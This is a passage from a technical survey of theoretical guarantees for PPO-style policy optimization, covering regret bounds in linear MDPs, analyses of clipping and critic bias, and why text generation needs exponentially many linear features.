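So whenever π* would do much better than the current policy according to Q̂, the update must bring the policy closer to π*. Suppose π* always takes the best action in the state with three actions. The loss on the left-hand side is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The update lowers the KL divergence from log 3 ≈ 1.10 to about 0.79. Estimates in this example are at most 1, so 1 replaces H, and the right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.30/0.5 ≈ 0.86.

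When summed over all batches, the KL terms cancel except for the first and last. The first is at most log A because the initial policy is uniform, and the last cannot be negative. With the best choice of α, the policy-optimization error is at most H²√(2BK log A). The number of actions has little effect on this bound, since log A is only 10.8 for 50,000 actions. The bound also holds for any sequence of Q-estimates between 0 and H, however inaccurate, because any inaccuracy in them counts toward the Bellman error.

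**Bellman error.** The covering argument shows that, with high probability, the linear prediction of the next value is within βu of the truth for all states and actions at once. After the bonus, the prediction is never too low and is too high by at most 2βu. For a fixed reward function, therefore,

$$-2\beta\,u_h(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_h^k(s,a) \;\le\; 0$$

Because δ is at most zero, the regret bound can omit its average under π*. This is the main purpose of the bonus, since π* may visit states for which the learner has no data. The bound still includes the average of −δ over states the learner visits, where −δ is at most twice the bonus. If the rewards change between batches, Zhong and Zhang add a term for the mismatch between old and new rewards. They show that one update raises any probability by at most αH times its new value, which keeps this term about as small as the policy-optimization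 error.

**Sum of the bonuses.** It remains to show that the bonuses along the learner's path become small. If the learner meets an unfamiliar feature vector, that vector enters the matrix Λ and makes similar vectors familiar. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result about such matrices, turns this into a bound. If the algorithm recomputes Λ after every episode and λ = 1, then at each step h

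$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_h(s_h^k,a_h^k)^2 \;\le\; 2d\,\log(K+1)$$

For d = 10 and a million episodes, the squared uncertainties add up to at most 276, although each could be as large as 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties add up to at most about 16,600, or an average of 0.017 per episode.

OPPO+ recomputes Λ only once per batch, so its bonuses are sometimes out of date. An outdated bonus can be more than twice as large as the up-to-date one only in a batch where the determinant of Λ at least quadruples. This happens in at most about d log K batches per step, and those batches add a smaller term to the regret.

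### The regret bound and the number of episodes

The bonuses add up to about H × β × √(dK), which is d^(3/2)H²K/√B. The policy-optimization error is about H²√(BK). Longer batches reduce the bonuses and increase the optimization error, and the two are equal when B = √(d³K). With this batch length, Zhong and Zhang's theorem gives, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) \;\lesssim\; d^{3/4}H^2K^{3/4} + d^{5/2}H^2K^{1/2}$$

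The theorem requires K to be at least d³, since otherwise a batch would be longer than the entire run. The bound is informative only when K exceeds d³H⁴, because otherwise the K^(3/4) term is at least HK, the maximum regret. The √K term, which comes from the outdated bonuses, is larger than the K^(3/4) term until K reaches d⁷.

Dividing by K gives the average loss per episode. To bring it down to ε, the theorem requires about

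$$K \approx \frac{d^3H^8}{\epsilon^4} + \frac{d^5H^4}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible reward, the leading term is 10¹⁵ and the other is 10¹¹. These numbers leave out constants and logarithms. The InstructGPT run had 256,000 episodes.

In such a run, each batch contains a billion episodes, so the policy changes a million times. With ten actions, α is about 0.0002, and one update changes any action's probability by only about 0.2%. To keep the average loss at 0.1 over ten steps, the bonus must fall to about 0.01 per step. With β at about 100,000, that takes 10¹⁴ visits to each situation if each of the ten features stands for a separate one.

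OPPO+ may have lower regret than this upper bound, because the bound covers the hardest linear MDP of the given size and each step of the proof may overestimate the error. Zhong and Zhang cite a lower bound on regret of about d√(H³K), which means that on some linear MDPs every algorithm needs roughly 10⁷ episodes for the same accuracy. They also cite value-based algorithms that match this lower bound, so OPPO+ does not have the best guarantee for a fixed reward function. Value-based algorithms learn Q-values and take the action with the highest estimate, whereas OPPO+ updates its policy gradually. Gradual updates are an advantage when rewards change, because an adversary can exploit a learner that switches completely to whichever action currently looks best.

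### Fresh returns instead of stored values

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for a policy-gradient method in linear MDPs. Their algorithm, PC-PG, maintains a policy cover, a random mixture of all the policies it has found so far. It improves a policy starting from the many different states the cover reaches, and gives a bonus for state-action pairs that the cover rarely reaches. PC-PG estimates Q-values from the total rewards of new episodes, so it does not have to recompute regression targets on old data and can handle infinitely many features.

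This approach is also less sensitive to errors in the linear model. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues requires the model error to be small for every state and action. PC-PG needs only a small average error over the states that a good policy visits, so the features may be poor elsewhere. Its disadvantage is that the amount of data it needs grows as 1/ε¹¹.

Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021), in *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, reduced this to 1/ε³ while keeping the tolerance for model errors. Their algorithm, COPOE, computes new bonuses and a new policy only when the determinant of the data matrix has doubled. This happens about d log N times over N rounds, whereas PC-PG solves a new problem in every round. COPOE also continues to explore state-action pairs that its data already cover fairly well, using a bonus like OPPO+'s.

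COPOE's other saving, which resembles PPO more closely, is to use one set of episodes for several policy updates. It corrects each recorded return with the product of the importance ratios for all the later actions in the episode, whereas PPO uses the ratio for a single action. The product's variance grows as the policies diverge, which limits how long the data remain useful.

Zanette and colleagues analyze their algorithm, COPOE, with discounted rewards and find that it needs about d³/((1 − γ)¹³ε³) samples. Zhong and Zhang compare this with the bound for their own algorithm, OPPO+, by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. COPOE's bound then grows more slowly than OPPO+'s as ε shrinks, but faster as H increases. With H = 10, COPOE's bound is smaller only if ε is below 0.00001.

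### Reaching the square-root rate

The exponent 3/4 in the regret of OPPO+ comes from the growing number of Q-estimates that define the policy. Sherman, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, trace the problem to truncation. Without truncation, d weights could represent the sum of all past predictions, because a sum of linear functions is linear, but a sum of truncated functions can't be represented this way.

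The algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up phase that ignores rewards and explores until u is at most 1/(2βH) for every action in most states. In these states, each step of the backward calculation adds an error of at most about 1/H. The total error over H steps is then at most about 1, so the estimates stay below 2H without truncation. The algorithm sets the value of the remaining states to zero. This has little effect because every policy has only a small probability of reaching them at any given step.

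The bonuses are not linear in the features either, so the algorithm updates them only when the determinant of Λ doubles. About d² log K numbers then describe the policy. The algorithm can update the policy in every episode, and Sherman and colleagues still prove a regret bound of about d²H^(7/2)√K. No algorithm can improve on the √K rate, although the bound's dependence on d and H is not optimal. The warm-up takes on the order of d²H^(7/2)√K episodes, which for d = H = 10 is a tenth of a run of 10¹³ episodes.

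Cassel and Rosenberg object that the warm-up is hard to implement and explores everything equally, whether or not it leads to rewards. They replace it with contracted features:

$$\bar\phi(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\sigma\big(\log K - \beta_w\,u(s,a)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where β_w is another constant. In a run of a million episodes, log K is 13.8. The factor σ is almost exactly 1 for pairs that the learner knows well. It is one half where β_w u equals 13.8, and about one millionth where β_w u is twice that. Predictions for unfamiliar pairs shrink toward zero, so the estimates stay bounded without truncation. The contraction factor stays fixed until the determinant of one of the data matrices has doubled. The algorithm then computes new factors and resets the policy to equal probabilities.

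The regret is about √(d³H⁴K), the same as for the value-based algorithm of Jin and colleagues. This is √(dH) times the lower bound, or 10 times when d and H are both 10. Cassel and Rosenberg attribute the gap to the lack of variance reduction, which the best value-based algorithms use but theorists have not yet applied to policy optimization with KL penalties, even in small finite MDPs.

### Learning an explicit policy

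In all these algorithms, the policy is implicit. It has no trained parameters of its own, and the program computes action probabilities from stored Q-estimates whenever it needs them. Lin and colleagues instead train a log-linear policy, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(x(s, a)ᵀθ) for a given vector x of d_x policy features. After each batch of data, they first calculate what the multiplicative update would do and then fit θ to the result:

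$$\theta_{k+1} \approx \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in C} \rho(s,a)\Big[x(s,a)^\top(\theta-\theta_k) - \alpha\,\hat Q_k(s,a)\Big]^2$$

The sum runs over a small set C of state-action pairs with weights ρ. Lin and colleagues choose the pairs and weights so that a good fit on C implies a good fit everywhere. C needs only slightly more than d_x pairs, and the program can select them before training because the choice depends only on x.

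The exact update generally lies outside the log-linear class, so each fit leaves an error that adds to the regret. If the policy features can represent every Q-estimate to within e, Lin and colleagues' bound implies an extra loss per episode of up to about 2H(1 + √(2d_x))e. For H = d_x = 10 this is 109e, so even an error of 0.001 in Q-values that range up to 10 could add a loss of about 0.1 per episode. A linear MDP does not guarantee a small e, because the algorithm truncates its Q-estimates, so they are not exactly linear. Lin and colleagues suggest using many more policy features than the d features of the MDP.

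Lin and colleagues also replace the bonus formula with random noise. They train about d copies of the critic by gradient descent on the regression loss, adding noise at every step, a method called Langevin Monte Carlo. They then use the highest of the copies' predictions. Where data are scarce, the copies disagree more and the maximum is higher, which has the same effect as a bonus. They prove that the Bellman error still lies between a multiple of −u and zero, so the rest of the proof still applies.

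An explicit policy also makes the covering number easy to bound, because d_x parameters per step describe the policy however often it changes. The algorithm needs about (d⁴ + d²d_x)H⁴/ε² episodes if it stores all its data, but about d⁴H⁸/ε⁴ if each update uses only new episodes from the current policy, as in PPO. For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the second case requires about a million updates with 10¹⁰ new episodes each.

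Lin and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on Atari games and reported that it performed comparably to PPO and to DQN, a standard value-based algorithm. Their theorems do not cover this version because the paper does not bound the fitting error or the covering number for neural networks.

The table compares the guarantees, again without constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of episodes for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1. For Lin and colleagues, it also uses d_x = 10, and for COPOE, it replaces 1/(1 − γ) with H.

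| Algorithm | Setting | Guarantee | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO (Cai and colleagues) | Linear mixture MDP | Regret dH²√K | 10⁸ |
| COPOE (Zanette and colleagues) | Linear MDP, discounted | d³/((1 − γ)¹³ε³) samples | 10¹⁹ |
| OPPO+ (Zhong and Zhang) | Linear MDP | Regret d^(3/4)H²K^(3/4) | 10¹⁵ |
| Sherman and colleagues | Linear MDP | Regret d²H^(7/2)√K | 10¹³ |
| Cassel and Rosenberg | Linear MDP | Regret d^(3/2)H²√K | 10⁹ |
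| Lin and colleagues, all data stored | Linear MDP, explicit policy | (d⁴ + d²d_x)H⁴/ε² episodes | 10¹⁰ |
| Lin and colleagues, new data only | Linear MDP, explicit policy | d⁴H⁸/ε⁴ episodes | 10¹⁶ |

The number for OPPO is not directly comparable with the others because d counts a different kind of feature in a linear mixture MDP. For linear MDPs, the bound for Cassel and Rosenberg's algorithm is a million times smaller than the bound for OPPO+ on the same problem, so much of the original 10¹⁵ came from the algorithm and its analysis, not the difficulty of linear MDPs.

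### Differences from PPO in practice

None of these algorithms clips probability ratios. In the example with three actions, the ratio for the best action after one update is 0.45/0.33 ≈ 1.36, above the usual clipping limit of 1.2. Proofs that include clipping, such as the one by Döring and colleagues, establish weaker results. OPPO+ also solves the KL-penalized problem exactly in every state, including states it has never visited, whereas PPO takes only a few gradient steps on sampled states.

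The name PPO is partly a matter of choice. Cai and colleagues use it because their algorithm's objective is nearly the same as that of KL-penalized PPO. Sherman and colleagues describe the same multiplicative update as the natural policy gradient, an older method that adjusts the gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The theorems apply to this family of updates and are not specific to PPO.

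Implicit policies also take a lot of computation to run. In the 10¹⁵-episode example, a late policy of OPPO+ depends on up to a million stored Q-estimates. Evaluating each estimate takes about d² = 100 operations per action, so choosing among ten actions takes about a billion operations. A language model needs only its current weights to generate a token. Lin and colleagues remove the dependence on stored estimates, and their method's computation per action is proportional to d_x.

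The critics also use data differently. OPPO+ fits each new Q-estimate to all the transitions it has recorded, while PPO normally discards a batch after a few updates. Lin and colleagues have a variant that uses only new data, which is closer to PPO in this respect, but its guarantee is much weaker than that of their variant with stored data.

Standard PPO has no exploration bonus, and language-model training relies mainly on the pretrained model to produce some good responses from the start. The regret proof depends on the bonus. Without it, the estimates can be too low in states that π* visits and the learner does not, and more data from the learner's own episodes would not reveal the error.

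## Guarantees for PPO as it is run, with clipping and reused data

Other proofs don't assume a linear MDP and cover more of PPO as engineers use it, such as clipping, a neural network trained by gradient steps, or several passes over the same data. The algorithms they analyze have no exploration bonus, so the proofs either assume the learner already reaches the important states or guarantee only convergence to a stationary point.

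Theorists studied the KL penalty before they studied clipping. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) noted that most theory concerned the KL penalty with its arguments in the order that OPPO+ uses, because that version is closely connected to mirror descent, but that nobody had studied it empirically. Clipping is harder to analyze because the clipped objective has no simple formula for its maximum, and its gradient jumps when a probability ratio crosses the edge of the clipping interval.

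### Clipping as a classification problem

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, proved that a clipped variant of PPO converges to a global optimum. A first version of the result appeared as *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021). The proof treats clipping as a classification problem. Maximizing the clipped objective is equivalent to minimizing a weighted hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers:

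$$|\hat A|\cdot \max\big\{0,\;\epsilon - \mathrm{sign}(\hat A)\,(\rho-1)\big\}$$

The sign of the advantage is the label, which determines whether the policy should raise or lower the action's probability, and its size is the weight. In the toy model, the opening token "1" has an advantage of +0.4. At a ratio of 1.1, the hinge loss is 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.04 and the clipped objective is 0.44. The two add up to 0.48 at every ratio, so their gradients are exact opposites, and the loss reaches zero at a ratio of 1.2.

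Huang and colleagues use this to explain why PPO may work with a rough critic. An advantage estimate with the wrong sign pushes the probability in the wrong direction, but a fairly accurate critic gets the sign wrong mainly when the advantage is close to zero, where the weight is also small.

For each state in the batch, their algorithm first applies several steps of mirror descent to the action probabilities, which gives a target policy. It then trains a two-layer network to match the target by regression. Another two-layer network estimates the Q-function. Standard PPO has no target policy and applies gradient steps directly to the policy network's weights.

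After n rounds, the best of the n policies is within order 1/√n of the optimum. The clipping range ε affects only the constant in this rate. It determines how many of the mirror-descent steps have any effect, and the step size determines how far each step moves the policy.

The theorem requires very wide networks that can represent the Q-function of every policy. It also assumes a bounded concentrability coefficient, which puts a fixed limit on the ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often the learner does. This assumption replaces the exploration bonus. For long texts, the limit may have to be enormous. If the optimal policy always writes the same 1,000-token response and the learner gives each token in it a probability of 0.9, the optimal policy reaches the end of that response about 10⁴⁶ times as often as the learner.

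### Penalties toward a reference policy

Many fine-tuning runs penalize the policy's distance from a fixed reference model. *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies clipped PPO with such a penalty and finds that the guarantee depends on the direction of the KL divergence used in the penalty.

The analysis covers a discounted MDP with a tabular softmax policy. It uses exact gradients and advantages, so there is no sampling error. The reference policy must give every action a positive probability, and training must be able to start in any state. The algorithm takes several gradient steps on the clipped objective before it updates the old policy.

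With the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), and suitable step sizes, the policy converges to the global optimum of the penalized objective at a linear rate, meaning the remaining gap shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. Fine-tuning normally uses the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), for which Liu and colleagues prove only convergence to a stationary point, plus a linear rate once the policy is close to the optimum.

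Their argument uses a Łojasiewicz inequality, which relates the gradient to the remaining gap:

$$\|\nabla V\|^2 \;\ge\; c\;p_{\min}^2\,\big(V^* - V\big)$$

Here V is the penalized value, V* is its maximum, and p_min is the lowest probability that the current policy gives to any action in any state. A small gradient implies a small gap between V and V* if p_min stays above a fixed positive level. If p_min can approach zero, the policy can get stuck far from the optimum, like the toy model that answers correctly once in a million attempts.

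The forward KL keeps p_min away from zero. Suppose the reference policy gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each. If the trained policy lowers one of them to 10⁻⁶, the forward KL is 6.2, and at 10⁻¹² it is 13.1. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a policy whose penalized value never falls below its starting level can't make any action's probability arbitrarily small. The reverse KL is about 0.69 in both cases, so a policy can lower an action's probability almost to zero with a limited penalty, and the gradient then does little to raise it again.

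The forward KL is worse than the reverse KL in two respects. Its objective becomes less smooth as probabilities fall, while the reverse KL has a single smoothness constant for all policies. Its constant c also contains the lowest reference probability, which the constant for the reverse KL does not.

For text, even the linear rate would be extremely slow. The constant c is proportional to the lowest starting probability of any state. If training started from every possible text prefix equally often, this probability would have thousands of zeros after the decimal point, and the guaranteed improvement per round would be at least as small. Liu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is a contextual bandit problem, in which the whole response is one action. This removes the intermediate states, but p_min is then the probability of the least likely response, which is just as small. The constant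 is also proportional to the penalty coefficient, so the argument provides no guarantee for runs that have dropped the penalty.

Part of the difficulty comes from the softmax. *Beyond SoftMax and Entropy* (Labbi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the softmax's exponential sample complexity with a polynomial bound for policies that use a different formula to turn parameters into probabilities. For log-linear policies, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves global convergence of a simplified algorithm, PPO-Lite, with a KL penalty and wide enough clipping thresholds.

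### Stationary points for general policies

Language models are not tabular policies. *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) covers a much wider range of policies, but does not prove convergence to an optimum. Its proof requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, action probabilities that are smooth functions of the parameters, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

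They don't assume a bounded score (the gradient of log π(a | s)), although most proofs for policy-gradient methods do. The assumption fails even for very small networks. For example, if the log-odds of an action are the product of two weights, the score can grow without limit as the weights grow.

The proof splits the clipped gradient into the true policy gradient and two errors, one from the samples that clipping removes and one from the change in the policy since sampling. The main step is to show that clipping can remove a sample only if the policy that collected the data gave the action a probability below a certain threshold. This threshold falls as the steps become smaller, so late in training clipping affects only very rare actions and its total effect vanishes.

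If the advantage estimates are unbiased, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1. With step sizes of 1/√n, the smallest expected squared gradient up to round n is of order log n/√n. If the estimates have a bias φ, training reaches only a neighborhood of a stationary point, where the bound on the squared gradient is proportional to φ and contains a factor of √A. Here A is the number of actions, so √A is about 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The smoothness constant contains 1/(1 − γ)³, which is infinite at γ = 1, so the bound does not apply directly to text generation with undiscounted rewards.

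Liu and colleagues object that the analysis covers only "a significantly simplified variant" of PPO. The variant's gradient formula drops a sample whenever its probability ratio leaves the clipping interval on either side. In standard PPO, whether a sample is dropped also depends on the sign of its advantage. If an action has a positive advantage and its ratio has fallen below the interval, standard PPO still gives it a gradient that raises its probability, but the simplified formula gives it no gradient.

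Jin, Li and Wang say they do not know whether their conditions are enough to prove that PPO reaches an optimum. Their convergence rate for PPO matches that of the ordinary policy gradient, up to a factor equal to the number of steps per batch. They suggest that PPO could have an advantage when sampling is the bottleneck, because it takes several steps on each sample.

### The bias from reused data

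That suggestion doesn't specify how many update steps PPO can safely take on one batch. Döring and colleagues answer this by treating PPO as gradient ascent with an error that grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data.

The error comes from two approximations in the surrogate gradient. To correct old data exactly, the algorithm would have to multiply the importance ratios of all actions up to the current step, but PPO keeps only the ratio of the current action. PPO also uses the advantages of the old policy, although the exact formula requires those of the new one. Döring and colleagues prove that the resulting bias grows at most linearly with the distance in parameters:

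$$\big\|\nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\big\| \;\le\; c\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|$$

where g is the expected surrogate gradient, including clipping.

In the toy model, for example, let p be the probability that the model opens with "1", and q the probability that it then writes "2". The expected reward is pq, and its gradient with respect to (p, q) is (q, p). The old policy has p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, so the gradient there is (0.8, 0.5).

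Suppose a few updates move the policy to p = 0.55 and q = 0.83. The true gradient is now (0.83, 0.55), but the surrogate gradient is still (0.8, 0.5) because it is based on the old policy, under which an opening "1" leads to a reward 80% of the time and half of all episodes reach the second choice after a "1". The bias is (0.03, 0.05), and its length, 0.058, equals the distance the parameters moved. All ratios are between 0.85 and 1.1, so clipping has no effect.

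The general proof works the same way. If the new policy replaced the old one in every state, the improvement would be the old policy's advantage averaged over the states the new policy visits, whereas the surrogate averages it over the states the old policy visits. If the score is bounded, the total variation distance between the two state distributions is at most a constant times the size of the parameter change.

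Reuse helps most when the learning rate is too low. Suppose the true gradient is available only at the start of each of 1,000 batches, and the relevant constants are all 1. With a learning rate of 0.001 and one step per batch, the bound on the squared gradient is 2. With 144 steps per batch, it is about 0.02, because the extra biased steps make up for the low learning rate. A single step per batch at the ideal learning rate of 1 would give 0.002, but nobody knows the ideal rate in practice. Extra steps can also do harm. On a simple quadratic, ideal gradient ascent reaches the maximum in one step, and any further biased step moves away from it.

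The main theorem of Döring and colleagues adds sampling. In each of C cycles, the algorithm samples episodes and stores N individual steps from them. It then passes over the stored data E times, shuffling it before each pass and dividing it into m minibatches. This follows PPO's usual update schedule closely, although the proof uses the simplified clipping on both sides of the interval. With learning rate η, the smallest expected squared gradient at the start of any pass is at most

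$$\frac{2\Delta}{\eta C E m} \;+\; c_1(\eta E m)^2 \;+\; \frac{c_2\,\eta E m}{\epsilon} \;+\; \frac{12\sigma^2}{N} \;+\; 12H^2G^2b^2$$

Here Δ is the gap between the initial reward and the highest achievable reward, σ² measures the sampling noise, G is the bound on the score, and b is the largest bias of any advantage estimate.

| Term | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 2Δ/(ηCEm) | The initial policy's distance from the best one | More updates |
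| c₁(ηEm)² | Change in the policy within a cycle | Smaller steps or fewer passes |
| c₂ηEm/ε | Samples that clipping removes | Smaller steps, fewer passes or a wider clipping interval |
| 12σ²/N | Sampling noise | More data per cycle |
| 12H²G²b² | Critic bias | A more accurate critic |

The first term shrinks as the number of updates per cycle increases, while the next two grow. With the best choice of that number, their sum falls roughly as 1/√C. The constant c₂ also grows in proportion to the number of actions A, and part of c₁ grows in proportion to A².

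The last term does not depend on the number of cycles, the learning rate or the batch size. For H = 1,000, a score bound of 1 and a bias of 0.01, it is 12 × 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,200. If the only reward is a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole response, every policy has a squared gradient of at most HG²/4 = 250, because the scores of different tokens are uncorrelated. Every policy, including an untrained one, therefore satisfies the bound of 1,200. This critic term falls below 250 only if the bias is below about 0.005, and below 1 only if the bias is below about 0.0003.

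Döring and colleagues consider the assumption about the critic undesirable but unavoidable, because there is no adequate theory of how well deep networks predict values. They call their constants "huge" and present the theorem as a way to understand PPO's structure, not as a source of practical numbers. They leave GRPO, which has no critic network, to future work.

### Learning the critic and the policy together

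Döring and colleagues assume a limit on the critic's bias without modeling how the critic learns. In real training, each policy update changes the values that the critic should predict, and the critic's errors distort the next policy update. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analyze the policy and critic updates together. Fine-tuning language models is one of their motivating applications.

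The algorithm uses each batch of B episodes for several joint updates of the policy and critic. Before each update, it recomputes the advantages with the current critic. It then applies PPO's standard clipped gradient to the policy and trains the critic to predict the rewards that followed. The policy's average KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch must stay below a budget κ.

The theorem bounds the average, over all updates, of the squared gradient of the policy's objective and of the squared distance between the critic's parameters and the best parameters for the current policy. After T updates, both averages are of order T^(−2/5), provided the learning rates and κ shrink at suitable rates and the batches grow. To bring both averages down to e, the algorithm needs about e^(−7/2) new episodes, multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. For e = 0.01, that is 10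 million episodes times the constant.

The bound weakens if the policy learns too fast relative to the critic. This interaction disappears if λ = 1 in generalized advantage estimation, because the advantage is then the actual return minus a baseline, and errors in the baseline do not bias the on-policy gradient. An extension covers asynchronous training, where updates may use parameters that are a limited number of steps old.

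The premises are strict. The critic must be able to represent the true value function, and its training loss must be well behaved around the best parameters. In addition, every relevant action must have a probability of at least p_min under every policy in the run. Su and colleagues use p_min to bound the importance ratio by R = 1/p_min, and the ratio bound appears in an error term that further training does not reduce:

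$$F = G^2\hat A_{\max}^2\Big[16R^2\min\Big\{1,\frac{N_{\text{traj}}}{4B}\Big\} + 8\kappa\,(1+\sqrt H)^2 + 8\kappa\,(1+1/\epsilon)^2\Big]$$

G is again the bound on the score, Â_max is the largest advantage estimate, and N_traj is the number of possible complete episodes. The first part covers the error from reusing a finite batch, the second covers the change in the policy since sampling, and the third covers the effect of clipping.

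For a language model, the first part of F is too large to be useful as it stands. The probabilities of A tokens sum to 1, so the lowest is at most 1/A and the default R is at least A. With 50,000 tokens, 16R² is at least 4 × 10¹⁰. Any feasible batch is far smaller than the number of possible responses, so the minimum in the formula is 1. Su and colleagues divide the objective by H, so no policy's squared gradient can exceed G²Â_max² if the true advantages are also at most Â_max. The first part of F is at least 40 billion times that limit.

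The paper's theorem also holds with any smaller ratio bound that the user can verify, so R can be far below 1/p_min if no probability rises much during an update. However, clipping doesn't provide such a bound. Qiang Liu (2026) derived the exact maximum of a clipped objective with a KL term and found that the optimal ratio can lie outside the clipping interval.

Suppose one action has a probability of 0.1 and an advantage of +0.9, and the only alternative has a probability of 0.9 and an advantage of −0.1. With a weak KL term, the objective improves as the bad action's ratio falls to 0.8, which is a probability of 0.72. The good action then has a probability of 0.28 and a ratio of 2.8, although clipping stops its term in the objective from increasing above a ratio of 1.2.

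Even with a verified bound of R = 1.2, the first part of F would be 23 times the largest possible squared gradient. A batch would need about six times as many responses as exist to bring it below that limit.

The other reply is a corollary for finite MDPs with a tabular critic, which stores one value per state. In this corollary, the number of combinations of step, state and action replaces the number of episodes. This is a large improvement if many paths pass through the same states. Su and colleagues construct a family of examples with 2^H paths but only 2H − 1 critic values. For H = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ paths and 1,999 values. In text generation, different token sequences never lead to the same state, because the state is the whole sequence. Su and colleagues warn that the resulting prefix tree can have exponentially many states.

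The rest of F is also large for long responses. At H = 1,000, the part for policy change is about 8,500κ, which exceeds the largest possible squared gradient unless κ is below about 0.0001. The clipping part is 288κ at ε = 0.2 and 968κ at ε = 0.1, so a narrower clipping interval makes the bound worse at a fixed κ, although it need not increase the actual bias.

Su and colleagues state that their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO" and that the constants are conservative. They tested parts of the theory in tiny MDPs. In an eight-step chain with 64 updates per batch, a slowly learning critic distorted the clipped gradient about five times as much as a fast one. They call these experiments checks of the mechanisms, not tests of the rate or the constants.

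The table compares the five main results. In the rates, n is the number of rounds, C the number of cycles and T the number of updates.

| Work | Main difference from standard PPO | Main premises | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mirror descent, then regression | Very wide networks, bounded concentrability | Best policy within order 1/√n of the optimum |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact gradients, tabular policy | Training can start in every state | Forward KL: global optimum at a linear rate. Reverse KL: stationary point, linear rate only near the optimum |
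| Jin, Li and Wang | Clipping ignores the advantage's sign | Smooth action probabilities | Smallest squared gradient of order log n/√n, plus a bias term |
| Döring and colleagues | Clipping ignores the advantage's sign | Bounded score, bounded critic bias | Smallest squared gradient of order 1/√C, plus noise and critic terms |
| Su and colleagues | Explicit KL budget, no advantage normalization | Minimum action probability, critic can represent true values | Average squared gradient and critic error of order T^(−2/5) |

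### Implementation details

All these proofs analyze the update rule, but PPO's success may depend heavily on other parts of the software. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with trust region policy optimization in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, and attributed most of PPO's advantage in reward to code details outside the core algorithm, such as reward scaling and a gradually falling learning rate. Döring and colleagues cite this study when they write that PPO's decisive practical advantages are hard to identify.

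Döring and colleagues also found a detail of this kind. Generalized advantage estimation averages several estimates that use different numbers of future steps, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per step. Near the end of an episode, the longer estimates do not exist, and the usual formula gives their weight to the longest one available. With λ = 0.95 and ten steps left, that estimate gets 63% of the weight, but it would get only 8% if the weights kept their intended proportions.

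Döring and colleagues corrected the weights and left the rest of a standard PPO program unchanged. The corrected version learned substantially faster over 20 runs on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task where the last moments are crucial. Their convergence theorem does not predict this improvement, because it depends on the advantage estimates only through their largest value and largest bias.

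Some details of language-model training also affect the theorems. For example, GRPO normalizes its advantages, but Su and colleagues prove their theorem for unnormalized advantages. They note that accounting for normalization would require another bias term.

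## Text generation as a linear Markov decision process: the dimension it needs

Zhong and Zhang's regret bound is useful for a language model only if a manageable number of features can represent the transitions of text generation.

### One feature for every prefix and token

Take a single prompt and ignore responses that end early. At step h, the model has written one of A^(h−1) prefixes and can add any of A tokens, which makes A^h pairs of prefix and token. Each pair produces a text that no other pair produces. Its row in the transition table therefore has a single 1, in a column where every other row has a 0. In the toy model with the tokens "1" and "2", the four pairs at the second step lead to "11", "12", "21" and "22", and the table is

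$$P_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In general, the table is an identity matrix with A^h rows, which has rank A^h. The number of features cannot be lower than the rank, so

$$d \;\ge\; A^h$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of features d must be at least 100,000 for the first step, 10¹⁰ for the second and 10¹⁵ for the third. In a 1,000-token response, the last transition that matters is the 999th, which leads into the final step H, so d must be at least 10^4,995. A feature map that covers n prompts needs n times as many features.

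This derivation uses only the definition of a linear MDP. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) uses the same rank argument for a learner whose permitted actions depend on its last w − 1 actions. It proves that a linear MDP with these dynamics needs at least m^(w−1) features for m actions. The learner's state drops the oldest action at every step, much as a language model with a full context window drops the oldest token. Even a language model that read only the last three tokens would therefore need at least 10¹⁵ features.

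Random transitions do not lower the required dimension if the text records their outcomes. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) points out that the states still form a tree when an agent's environment inserts tool outputs into the text. Two different state-action pairs then never lead to the same text, so their rows in the transition matrix have no positive entries in common, and the rank is still the number of pairs. A robot arm's states do not form a tree, because the arm can reach the same joint positions by many paths.

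A slightly inaccurate linear model needs just as many features. Suppose each row of the model's table is within a total variation distance of less than 1/2 from the true row. Each diagonal entry is then larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and a square matrix with this property has full rank. The bound of Jin and colleagues tolerates only errors far smaller than 1/2, so any approximation good enough for that bound needs all A^h features.

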